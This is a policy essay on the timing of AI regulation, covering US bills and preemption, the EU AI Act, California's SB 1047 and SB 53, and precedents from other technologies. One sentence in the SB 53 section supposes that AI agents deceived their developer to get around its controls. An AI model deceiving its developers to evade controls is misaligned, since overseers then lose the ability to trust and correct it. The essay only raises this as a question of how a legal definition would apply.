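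Democrats have many AI bills but disagree over whether to license developers, charter them like banks, make them liable for harm or tax them. Representative Ted Lieu plans to push a bill requiring companies to be able to shut their systems down, Representative Ro Khanna wants to ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards exist, and Senator Maria Cantwell proposes federal safety standards and audits before release. Some incoming committee leaders are also lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their committees. National Law Review expects attention to shift quickly to the 2028 presidential race, so the window for passing AI laws may be shorter than the two-year term.

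Chip controls may become law first. The scandal over Jensen Huang's ties to a former Megaspeed executive led members of both parties to seek stricter export rules in the annual defence bill, which Congress normally passes even when other bills fail. They could draw on several existing bills, including one that would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. Johnson and Jeffries both supported adding chip restrictions, but Congress had not settled the text when Lau and colleagues wrote on 1 December.

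| Period | Problem | Proposal | Support in power | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | ChatGPT | No detailed bill with broad support | President Biden and some senators | Executive order, revoked in 2025 |
| Spring 2026 | Mythos | Draft executive order | White House, under industry pressure | Voluntary 30-day review |
| September 2026 | Hugging Face break-in | FRONTIER Act and dozens of others | President opposed, Democrats waiting | Voluntary accord |
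| November 2026 | Nvidia scandal | Existing chip bills | House leaders of both parties | Talks on the defence bill |

In each of the first three cases, the government adopted measures the president could take alone, and no statute was passed. A detailed bill was available in the second and third cases but not in the first.

### How preemption could close state action

A federal law can override, or preempt, state laws on the same subject. It may set a ceiling, which bars states from requiring more than Congress did, or a floor, which lets them require more but not less.

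The FRONTIER Act, as Obernolte and Trahan introduced it, would act mostly as a ceiling on state AI regulation. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. They could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and apply their general laws. The June draft limited the preemption to three years, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

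"Three years is a lifetime in AI," Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, said at a debate described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). If METR's time horizon kept doubling about every four months, it would double nine times in three years. A state that discovered a flaw in the federal reporting rules in the first year could do nothing about it for two more years unless Congress acted.

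Supporters of federal preemption reasonably object to leaving AI law to the states. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, counted 131 AI laws enacted by state legislatures in 2025. Its president, Matt Schruers, argues that conflicting definitions and duties fall hardest on small businesses. Frazier (2025), in *Following Trump Executive Order on AI Congress Must Act*, adds that without a federal law, California in effect governs 300 million Americans who did not consent to its laws. He also thinks California and New York have written rigid thresholds that AI will soon make obsolete.

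His point about consent is a good argument for a federal law. His point about rigid thresholds applies at least as much to Congress, which might be slow to correct a law once it had passed one. Congress has passed no general AI safety law since 2023, so preemption would restrain the states that have acted and rely on Congress to start. An expiry date helps, because Congress would have to return to the subject or let the states regulate again, although the industry would surely lobby for an extension.

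The elections have made a ceiling less likely. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a new version with a floor, which would let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The new version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new models. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Relief from state laws is a large part of what the industry and the White House want from a federal bill, so removing it may have lost Trahan the votes and the presidential signature she needs. Supporters of regulation may have to choose between a modest law with a ceiling and no federal law before 2029.

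The administration can also discourage state laws without Congress. It can sue states and withhold money, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting parts of laws like Colorado's. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to void a state law. Courts may well agree, but Colorado replaced its law with a milder one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. The lawsuits may not have been the main reason. Still, a state that fears losing money or fighting a long case may weaken or drop its law without a ruling.

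### Whether a window reopens in time

Federal interest in AI rules grew in 2023, declined by 2025 and returned in 2026. This can be read as evidence that waiting does less harm than advocates of early action claim, because another window follows a missed one. Senator Mark Warner told the Associated Press that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment". Congress acted quickly during the 2008 financial crisis and at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The delay on AI may also have prevented mistakes, since a law written in 2023 would probably have relied heavily on training compute, which has become a less reliable sign of what a model can do.

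The same history suggests that a political window may reopen only after people have been harmed. Congress had considered a stricter drug law since 1933 without passing one. In 1937, an American company sold a medicine made with a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. Congress passed a good law the next year, adding a requirement that companies show a new drug is safe before they sell it.

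The earlier model can include windows that reopen. In its base case, acting now is worth 22. If the window has a 60% chance of closing for good, waiting is worth only 14.4. Now suppose that a closed window has a 50% chance of reopening after an incident. If a law adopted then brings the same benefit as one adopted after an ordinary wait, which is 90, waiting is worth 25.2, so the government should wait. But the incident does harm, and legislators may write the law badly. If these problems reduce the late law's benefit to less than about 63, acting now is better again.

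For cyberattacks, a law passed late might keep most of its benefit. The Hugging Face break-in drew a lot of attention and did limited damage, and more incidents of that size could prompt Congress to act before anything much worse happens. An engineered epidemic or a model that nobody can shut down might come without such a warning. Relying on the window to reopen therefore means assuming that society can recover from the first serious incident.

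Laws passed in a crisis can also be bad. President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it included surveillance powers that the Justice Department had already wanted. Congress set 16 of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and renewed the other two for a limited time. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that one of those two did not authorize the government's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. An expiry date is therefore weaker protection against a bad AI law than it seems, at least while the fear that produced the law persists.

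In a crisis, legislators tend to adopt whatever proposal is available, even if it has little to do with the event. The Nvidia scandal concerned a chief executive's personal relationships and a customer suspected of smuggling. It is some evidence for stricter enforcement, but hardly any for a permanent ban on chip sales to China, which would also prevent the government from adjusting its policy. After a serious AI accident, Congress might likewise adopt the Sanders–Casar ban, emergency shutdown powers or another voluntary accord, depending on who was in power and which proposal was already drafted.

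Reopening is also slow, even when attention returns suddenly. The new Congress first meets almost six months after the Hugging Face break-in. If it passed a licensing law by mid-2027 and the licensing system took two years to build, the first licences would come in mid-2029, about three years after the break-in that made the law possible.

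## What happened to AI rules written early and to those written late

If Congress passes a licensing law in 2027, some people will call it premature and others overdue, and both could be right. A rule is premature if it restricts something that proves harmless, or if it misses the real danger because the people who wrote it misjudged where the technology was going. It is late if it arrives after the harm, or after the companies it covers have become strong enough to resist it.

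A rule that looks wrong in hindsight may still have been a sensible decision. In the base case of the earlier model, acting now can be right even with a 60% chance that the danger isn't real, so a government that acted on this basis would raise more false alarms than true ones. To judge an early rule fairly, we have to ask what policymakers could have known when they wrote it.

### The EU AI Act

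The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and placed heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. It imposed few or no duties for most other systems. The provider of a chatbot mainly had to make sure users knew they were talking to a machine.

This approach works if the maker of a system knows what it will be used for, but a general-purpose model can write poems, screen job applicants and look for software flaws. Member states noticed the problem before ChatGPT appeared, but the position they adopted in December 2022, six days after its release, left the details to the Commission. The European Parliament added duties for the models themselves in June 2023. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules that November, partly to protect their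 own young AI companies, and negotiators reached a deal in December.

Developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The law presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. These duties have applied since August 2025.

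Few known models exceeded the threshold when negotiators chose it, but Epoch AI counted more than 30 that did by June 2025. Some strong models also fall below it. DeepSeek's base model of December 2024, for example, used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A standard estimate of training compute is six operations per training token for each parameter in use, which puts the model at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold.

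However, the negotiators allowed for such errors. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites the EU law as an example of flexible drafting. The regulator can also consider a model's test results, its number of users and other measures, and a scientific panel can issue alerts about models below the threshold.

The high-risk rules from 2021 have fared worse. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses such as hiring. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* records that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect six days before that date. The law postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives Europe's standards committee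 time to publish the technical standards that set out how companies can comply.

| Part of the AI Act | First drafted | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | 2021 | In force since February 2025, with additions in December 2026 |
| High-risk uses | 2021 | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | 2022–2023 | In force since August 2025 |
| 10²⁵ threshold | 2023 | In force, but a weaker sign of what a model can do |

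An unfair hiring system can still do the harm that the Commission described in 2021, so the postponement does not show that the high-risk categories were wrong. The larger mistake was underestimating how long it would take to write the technical standards. Companies cannot easily prove that a system is accurate enough until a standard specifies how to measure accuracy. The high-risk rules will now take effect more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

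The delay also leaves little time to learn from trials. Member states now have until 2 August 2027 to set up "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test AI under a regulator's supervision, according to the law firm VdA. The duties for hiring systems begin only four months later. Changing a deadline in its final week rewards companies that ignored it. Companies that prepared on time paid for compliance work well before they had to, and they may wait next time.

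The Omnibus also added rules that came late. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes new bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026. An app that turned ordinary photographs of women into nudes had caused an outcry in 2019, but the 2021 proposal required little more than a label on such images.

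National Law Review warns companies not to treat the Omnibus as a broad pause in regulation. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

If the EU had waited until 2024 to propose the AI Act, it would have known about general-purpose models from the start and might have set more realistic deadlines. But because it started early, negotiators already had a bill to amend when ChatGPT made these models a public concern. The Commission proposed a related law on liability for AI harms in September 2022, and announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal for lack of agreement. An AI Act proposed in 2024 could also have failed to win agreement.

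### California's year of delay

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers to put safeguards in place before training a very large model. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but he objected to a rule based on a model's cost and size. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also thought the bill ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting.

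He then asked a group of researchers for advice, and their report came out in June 2025. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, a narrower law. The table compares the two bills, using the committee's analysis and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
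| Dangerous models | Release banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown ability | Required before training | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Changes to coverage | By a new state board | By the legislature, on official advice |

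The delay brought some improvements. Critics had called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. They also objected to identity checks on cloud customers and new liability, according to the Carnegie Endowment. SB 53 has none of these provisions. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, protects employees who report dangers, and bans materially false statements about those risks. It also had much wider support than the earlier bill, including a 37–0 vote in the state Senate and Anthropic's endorsement.

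But SB 53 does not address Newsom's main objection. It keeps the same compute threshold, which DeepSeek's model fell below by a factor of about 30, and it exempts smaller companies from most duties. It may also be slower to update than the vetoed bill would have been, because the legislature has to pass a new law to change the threshold.

The evidence that arrived during the year was mixed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom had requested, describes the growing use of compute to generate answers. That growth supported his doubts about a threshold based on training compute.

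Most of the new evidence about danger supported the concerns behind the bill. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test, and in April 2025 the company said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May because it could not rule out that they were needed. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the company's early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. Much of this evidence came from the companies' own tests, which may have overstated their products' abilities, though admitting such dangers also invites regulation.

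The evidence of danger therefore grew while the proposed law became weaker. Legislators dropped outside audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The committee says legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. These changes seem to have come more from bargaining than from new knowledge. In the earlier model, this weakening is part of *L*, because the measure stayed available but lost some of its benefit.

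Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that disclosure alone does not adequately address catastrophic risk, and rates several parts of SB 1047 more highly. It compares what the two texts require. Nobody knows whether SB 1047's proposed state board would have hired capable staff, or whether auditors would have found anything the companies had missed.

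The incidents of 2026 exposed another problem with SB 53. If someone steals a model's weights, the developer has to report it as a critical incident only if the theft leads to death or injury. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reports that legislators had weakened the requirement to report hacking. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would probably count only if OpenAI's agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and lawyers could argue either side of that question. Legislators writing the definition of a critical incident after July 2026 could have tested it against a real case, which is an advantage of waiting.

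New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The amendments cut the penalties to $1 million and $3 million, but kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and added a state oversight office. Illinois legislators were considering published safety plans and yearly outside audits in 2025, according to Bommasani and colleagues, and the state's SB 315 followed.

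Legislators writing later laws can learn from earlier ones, but they can also copy their compromises. SB 53, for example, gave New York's governor a weaker text to negotiate towards. If Congress overrides state laws, the states may not learn which version works better.

### The six-month pause requested in 2023

In an open letter published on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk were among the early signatories. None of the leading developers agreed to stop.

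Koh and Sanguanmoo consider the letter premature largely because there has been no significant harm since then. A practical objection is that a pause would mostly have held back rivals still trying to match GPT-4, since Sam Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5. With models no stronger than GPT-4, researchers had few of the more worrying behaviours to study, and a six-month pause would not have given them many more.

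The letter asked developers to use the pause to write shared safety protocols and have independent experts check them. Its supporters can point out that in 2026, more than three years later, the companies that signed the White House accord were still arranging outside auditors. By then the Hugging Face break-in had happened, and Amodei and many employees of frontier companies were asking for ways to slow down.

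These facts support an early start on preparation more clearly than an early pause. If the pause had delayed every later model by six months, the Hugging Face break-in would have happened in January 2027 instead of July 2026, with no better protection unless someone had used the extra time. Six months would also have been too short for much of the preparation, since the EU had not finished its technical standards more than five years after proposing the AI Act.

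The letter might also have discredited later calls for caution, as Bostrom fears a premature pause would. Any such effect does not seem to have been large, because several company leaders who had not supported slowing down in 2023 supported it in 2026.

### How many alarms are false?

Researchers have tried to find out which error is more common by studying other technologies, which have longer histories. The best-known attempt is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). Most of its cases are "false negatives", in which nobody acted on early warnings.

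Leaded petrol is one of the clearest cases in which decades of waiting produced little evidence, because hardly any independent researchers were looking for it. In 1925, many experts warned of its dangers at an American hearing, and an alcohol additive would have worked equally well. The United States chose lead anyway, and other countries followed. For several decades, most of the research came from industry or from scientists it paid. In the 1960s and 1970s, independent researchers showed that people's bodies contained hundreds of times more lead than before the industrial revolution. When countries phased the fuel out, the lead in children's blood fell quickly.

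In Japan, officials identified Minamata disease in 1956 and traced it to a chemical factory's waste. The government did not stop the pollution or ban people from eating the contaminated fish. It accepted that methylmercury had caused the disease only after the company stopped using the responsible process in 1968. Having better evidence earlier might not have helped much, because the government had put industrial growth ahead of public health.

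The agency's report also includes a study by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner of the opposite error, regulating a danger that does not exist. They began this work in a 2007 article with Martin Krayer von Krauss, "Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health." They searched the literature on science policy and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases in which someone claimed that a government had made this error.

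Only four of the cases examined were accepted as false alarms: swine flu in the United States, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and southern corn leaf blight. The others were real risks, alarms that never led to regulation, trade-offs between risks, or cases that the evidence had not yet settled. The European Environment Agency concludes that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

In at least one of the four accepted cases, the mistake did serious harm. In 1976, the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. The vaccine harmed some of them, and a few died. The mistake over saccharin did less damage because Congress stopped a proposed ban in 1977 and required a warning label instead. Scientists later found that the tumours it caused in rats involved a process that does not occur in people, and the label requirement ended in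 2000.

Hansen and Tickner agreed that four of 88 alleged false alarms were false, but that proportion doesn't measure how many early rules were mistaken. To find that, they would have needed a list of early rules, including those that nobody complained about. A fair test would start from warnings listed before the outcomes were known.

Their definition of a false alarm also leaves out some mistakes. A very expensive rule against a small danger does not count, because the danger is real. Unsettled cases may include harmless products that nobody can prove safe. A ban can even prevent people from discovering that it was unnecessary, because too few of them use the product to learn its effects.

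The comparison with false negatives has a similar weakness. The report's editors chose its other topics with advice from an advisory board, the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy devoted to occupational and environmental health. The chapter authors had often worked on the hazards themselves. This selection was reasonable for finding experts on missed warnings, but it cannot show how common missed warnings are. In a sympathetic review, also titled *Late lessons from early warnings*, Meynen (2013) objects that the report treats each hazard in a separate chapter.

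Hrudey and Leiss (2003), in *Risk management and precaution*, reach a less reassuring view by treating early evidence like a medical screening test. When serious dangers are rare, most alarms can be false even if the evidence is fairly good. Suppose 20 of 1,000 new technologies are dangerous, and early evidence raises an alarm for 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones. There will be 18 true alarms and 98 false ones, so about one alarm in six will be real, and two dangerous technologies will be missed.

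Acting on all the alarms is still better than ignoring them if each true alarm prevents more than 5.4 times the harm caused by acting on a false one. Leaded petrol did far more damage than a needless label on saccharin. Hansen and Tickner may therefore be right that societies lose more from missed warnings than from false alarms, even though their 88 cases cannot establish it.

### Two disputed examples of early regulation

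Critics of early regulation often cite the American Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Record companies feared that people would use digital tape recorders to make perfect copies of music. Congress required the recorders to block copies of copies and made the manufacturers of recorders and blank media pay royalties to the music industry.

The law covered only devices designed or sold mainly to record music, so it did not apply to personal computers. In 1999, a federal appeals court held that it did not cover an early MP3 player either, because the player copied its files from a computer. Napster began letting people share music online the same year. The law burdened a product that few consumers bought and did almost nothing to limit the copying that soon followed.

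Congress had not rushed, however. Digital tape recorders had been on sale in Japan since 1987, and the law resulted from years of negotiation between record companies and electronics manufacturers. Although the law was late for tape, it was early for computers, and waiting another two years would probably not have helped because file sharing was still seven years away. A law based on what people did with recordings might have lasted longer than one based on a kind of machine. A rule that defines a dangerous AI model by its training compute could fail in a similar way.

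Nuclear power is a much larger case and harder to judge. Kharecha and Hansen estimated in "Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power" (2013) that nuclear plants prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009 by replacing fossil fuels. If excessive regulation blocked even a tenth as much nuclear power as was built, it could have caused about 180,000 deaths.

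It is less clear how much of the industry's decline regulation caused. American plants became far more expensive to build in the 1970s and 1980s. "Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design" (Eash-Gates and colleagues, 2020) attributed over half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as supervising workers. It also found that safety rules explained only part of the rise in the cost of containment buildings. But regulation may have caused some of the soft costs too, because builders who must redesign a plant halfway through construction to meet new rules need more engineers and supervisors.

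Nuclear power isn't a clear example of acting too early either. Many of the expensive American requirements came in the 1970s, when dozens of plants were already running or under construction, and after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The European Environment Agency includes Chernobyl and Fukushima among its "late lessons". People who disagree about nuclear power can therefore cite it as evidence of acting too early or of waiting too long.

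### Restraint and entrenched industries

Adam Thierer has argued for restraint in regulating technology since well before ChatGPT. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argues that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone can show that serious harm is likely. He warns that a society that regulates against every imagined disaster also loses benefits it could not foresee. His main example is the internet, which the American government left largely unregulated in the 1990s. In 2024, he proposed a "learning period" during which governments would hold off on new AI rules.

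Joshua Levine makes a similar case against state and local AI laws in a 2025 paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He focuses on opportunity cost, meaning the medicines, companies and jobs that never appear because a rule discourages them. He wants legislators to check first whether existing law covers a problem, and he prefers pilot programmes and regulatory sandboxes to broad rules. He also expects large companies to influence complex rules and then use them against smaller competitors, which cannot afford as many lawyers.

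Levine presents the EU as a warning. The seven largest American technology companies are worth 20 times as much as the seven largest European ones, and he blames Europe's precautionary regulation for much of the gap. But most of those American companies became dominant before the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, and Europe also has less venture capital and a more divided market.

Android apps provide better evidence for Levine's argument. In "GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps" (2022), Janssen and colleagues found that about a third of available apps disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have been worthless or intrusive, but the result still suggests that a broad rule can prevent a lot of experimentation. It also supports exempting small developers, as SB 53 largely does.

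However, a government may find an industry much harder to regulate once it is rich. *Late lessons from early warnings* describes how American producers of beryllium, a metal used in nuclear weapons, hired public relations firms to dispute evidence that legal exposure levels were making workers ill. When the evidence became too strong to deny, the producers found a new reason to delay a stricter limit. Bommasani and colleagues draw similar lessons from tobacco and oil, although they caution that AI companies may have different motives, since many have asked for transparency.

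The history of internet law also supports this reply. In 1996, Congress passed Section 230, which protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. The protection helped the industry grow, as Thierer says. But by the time politicians in both parties wanted to change it, the companies it protected were among the largest in the world. Congress has narrowed it significantly only once, in 2018, for sex trafficking. A permissive rule can be as hard to undo as a strict one, so governments may also regret restraint.

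Levine's concern about large companies is compatible with the concern about entrenchment, because a company can use a complex rule against its rivals one year and lobby against a stricter rule the next. In practice, a rule can be judged by whether it makes the largest companies easier or harder to supervise later. A duty to report incidents gives the government information it can use against them, while a licence that only three companies can afford may leave the government dependent on those three.

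### Why these cases give no error rate

Too few AI laws exist to show which error is more common. Suppose half of all early AI laws turn out to be mistakes. A random sample of four would have a 31% chance of including at most one mistake and the same chance of including at least three. The actual laws are even weaker evidence than a random sample of four, because New York and California worked from each other's drafts and both drew on SB 1047.

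The laws are also too recent for anyone to know whether they prevent disasters. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 2% each year and a good law cut it to 1%, the chance of no catastrophe over two years would be 96% without the law and 98% with it. Two years without a catastrophe would therefore be little evidence that the law worked or that it was useless.

Researchers can check smaller effects sooner, such as whether SB 53 gives the state information it would not otherwise have had. California's emergency services office must send the legislature its first summary of incident reports by 1 January 2027. If it contains only incidents newspapers had already covered, the state will have learned very little from the law in its first year.

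## Preparing now and committing to act on conditions

Besides passing a complete law or simply waiting, a government can prepare for a later law, or it can pass one now that applies only after someone observes a stated condition. Either way, it hopes to keep its options open without suffering the full consequences of a false alarm.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock make the fullest case for preparation. Under the strategy they call "radical optionality", governments would avoid strict AI rules for now but prepare to regulate competently in case the need becomes clear.

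Their argument starts from four assumptions. The next ten years might bring AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. A technology with such important military uses will need some government oversight. And governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the technology exists. The case for starting early depends heavily on this last assumption, because a government that could hire good inspectors in a month would lose little by starting late.

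The measures would require developers to report test results and incidents to the government and to publish their safety policies, which auditors would later check. Employees who warn officials about a danger would have legal protection. Public testing institutes would get more money and a permanent mandate. Regulators would define which models the rules cover, so they could update the definition without a new law. The government would also write security standards to stop foreign states from stealing model weights, and it might keep a "reserve corps" of private experts for emergencies.

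The strategy is radical because Winter and Bullock would commit almost unlimited money, effort and political capital to it. They argue that even a 5% chance of making the transition to advanced AI go better would justify this. Their argument is persuasive for money. Britain already gives its AI Security Institute about ten times as much as the United States gives its counterpart, and both sums are tiny compared with the possible harm. But a legislature can't simply create more political capital. Members of Congress who spend a session on a reporting bill may have no time or votes left for anything else.

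### How light the burden is

Winter and Bullock claim that these measures would impose only negligible burdens on AI companies. This is easy to believe of reporting requirements. Whistleblower protection also requires very little of a company, although a badly drafted rule could lead to frivolous lawsuits or help departing employees take trade secrets. SB 53 protects only certain employees who work on catastrophic risks. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would cover warnings about "substantial and specific" dangers even if the company had broken no law.

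Winter and Bullock concede that audits take more work, because outsiders need access to a company's secrets, but they think good design can keep the burden small. Some leading companies have asked for audits.

The claim looks weakest on security. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks, partly to better protect its model weights. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei described the resulting delays as costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

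Winter and Bullock propose voluntary security standards, which companies would have to meet only to win federal grants and contracts. Such standards could place little burden on companies. But standards strong enough to stop the best-resourced foreign intelligence services would slow a company down a great deal, and weaker ones might not protect model weights from the thieves who matter most. Companies would also benefit, because the same security protects their secrets from competitors.

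### What preparation has to achieve

In the earlier numerical example, acting now is worth 22 and waiting is worth 18 at a closing probability of 50%, so the government should act. Now suppose that preparing costs 3 and cuts the closing probability to 10%. Preparing and then deciding is worth 36 × 0.9 − 3 = 29.4, which is more than either acting now or waiting without preparing.

This advantage over acting now disappears if preparation costs more than 10.4, or if it costs 3 but leaves the closing probability above about 31%. If the closing probability is below about 18% without preparation, the government does better to save the 3 and wait.

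The table changes one assumption at a time. Acting now is worth 22 in every row.

| Change to the example | Prepare, then decide | Wait unprepared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.4 | 18 |
| Preparation costs 12 | 20.4 | 18 |
| Closing probability falls only to 35% | 20.4 | 18 |
| Evidence arrives only half the time | 21.3 | 13.5 |
| Being late loses 40 of the benefit, not 10 | 18.6 | 12 |
| Government uses the measure only 70% of the times it should | 19.7 | 12.6 |

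Preparing is better than waiting unprepared in every row, but any of these changes makes it worse than acting now. The right kind of preparation can undo some of the changes. If it includes a reporting rule that raises the chance of evidence from 50% to 75%, its value in the fourth row rises from 21.3 to about 25.4. If it shortens the build time enough that the loss from being late falls back to 10, its value in the fifth row returns to 29.4. A government that secures the legal power to license developers but hires nobody to run the system stays in the fifth row and would have done better to act at once.

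*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) finds a similar rule for companies deciding whether to deploy an AI system now, run a small pilot or wait. In Tewari's model, a pilot is better than waiting exactly when the capability it builds is expected to be worth more than the pilot costs. Because a system installed today may capture only a small share of later improvements, faster AI progress can make a company postpone full deployment while giving it more reason to experiment.

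Laws can have the same weakness. If a statute fixes a compute threshold, the government can use little of what it later learns about which models are dangerous. A regulator that can change the threshold can use more. In the model by Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, a company should adopt a sufficiently adaptable system at once. The analogy to law is limited because the model leaves out competitors and the company can always adopt later.

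### What has to start first

Preparations that take a long time need to start before anyone is sure they are necessary. For example, if the United States and China agreed to limit large training runs, each government would want proof that the other was complying, without revealing its own models. A way to provide that proof would take a long time to develop.

Yonadav Shavit described one way to provide this in "What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?" (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and developers would keep records of each training run. Inspectors would check that the snapshots matched the records, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could assemble a large secret stock. "Verifying International Agreements on AI" (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, added monitoring devices attached to the chips and methods that rely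 on people, such as whistleblower programmes. It found that many of the necessary technologies had not yet been built or thoroughly tested.

Engineers can't add some features to chips already in use. Nvidia's recent generations of AI chips have come out about two years apart, so leaving a feature out of one design may delay it by two years. Older chips will still be in use after the feature is introduced. If total compute grows by a factor of 1.9 each year, as the Institute for Progress expected for China, they would still provide about 28% of it two years later. Separate devices could monitor these chips sooner, if they worked and both countries allowed them into their data centres.

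Suppose a government wants several kinds of preparation ready by January 2030. The duration for safeguards is based on Anthropic's experience. The company adopted its first safety policy in September 2023 and activated the stricter protections it called ASL-3 in May 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). The other durations are assumptions.

| Preparation | Time needed | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting rule | 6 months | July 2029 |
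| Safeguards like ASL-3 | 20 months | May 2028 |
| Licensing agency | 2 years | January 2028 |
| Verification features in most chips | 4 years (2 to design, 2 to replace older chips) | January 2026 |

On these assumptions, it is already too late for verification through new chips by 2030. A government that might want a treaty by then should pay for the monitoring devices now and ask chipmakers to include the features in their next design, even if it is far from deciding on the treaty. The reporting rule has the latest deadline, but adopting it early has a separate benefit, because the government could learn from the reports which of the slower projects it needs.

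### Promises tied to a threshold

An if–then commitment is a promise to take a stated measure once someone observes a stated condition. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the idea with METR in 2023, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The condition is met if a model's advice can give someone with a college education but no relevant expertise a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He suggests a chance above 10% as one possible definition of "substantial". The developer may then release the model only in a form from which a determined user can't extract such advice, and must store it where terrorists are highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do both shouldn't release or even keep the model.

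People who disagree about AI timelines can still agree to require strong safeguards once AI reaches a specified capability. Someone who expects that capability next year would expect the safeguards then too, while someone who thinks it will never arrive would expect little cost beyond testing for it.

It is hard to know when a model has crossed the threshold. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, in which novices try to build the weapon. Researchers can give people harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, but these studies are slow and expensive, so most tests are much easier, such as questions about biology. A model that fails an easy test probably isn't dangerous, but one that passes may or may not be, so these tests become uninformative just as models approach the threshold.

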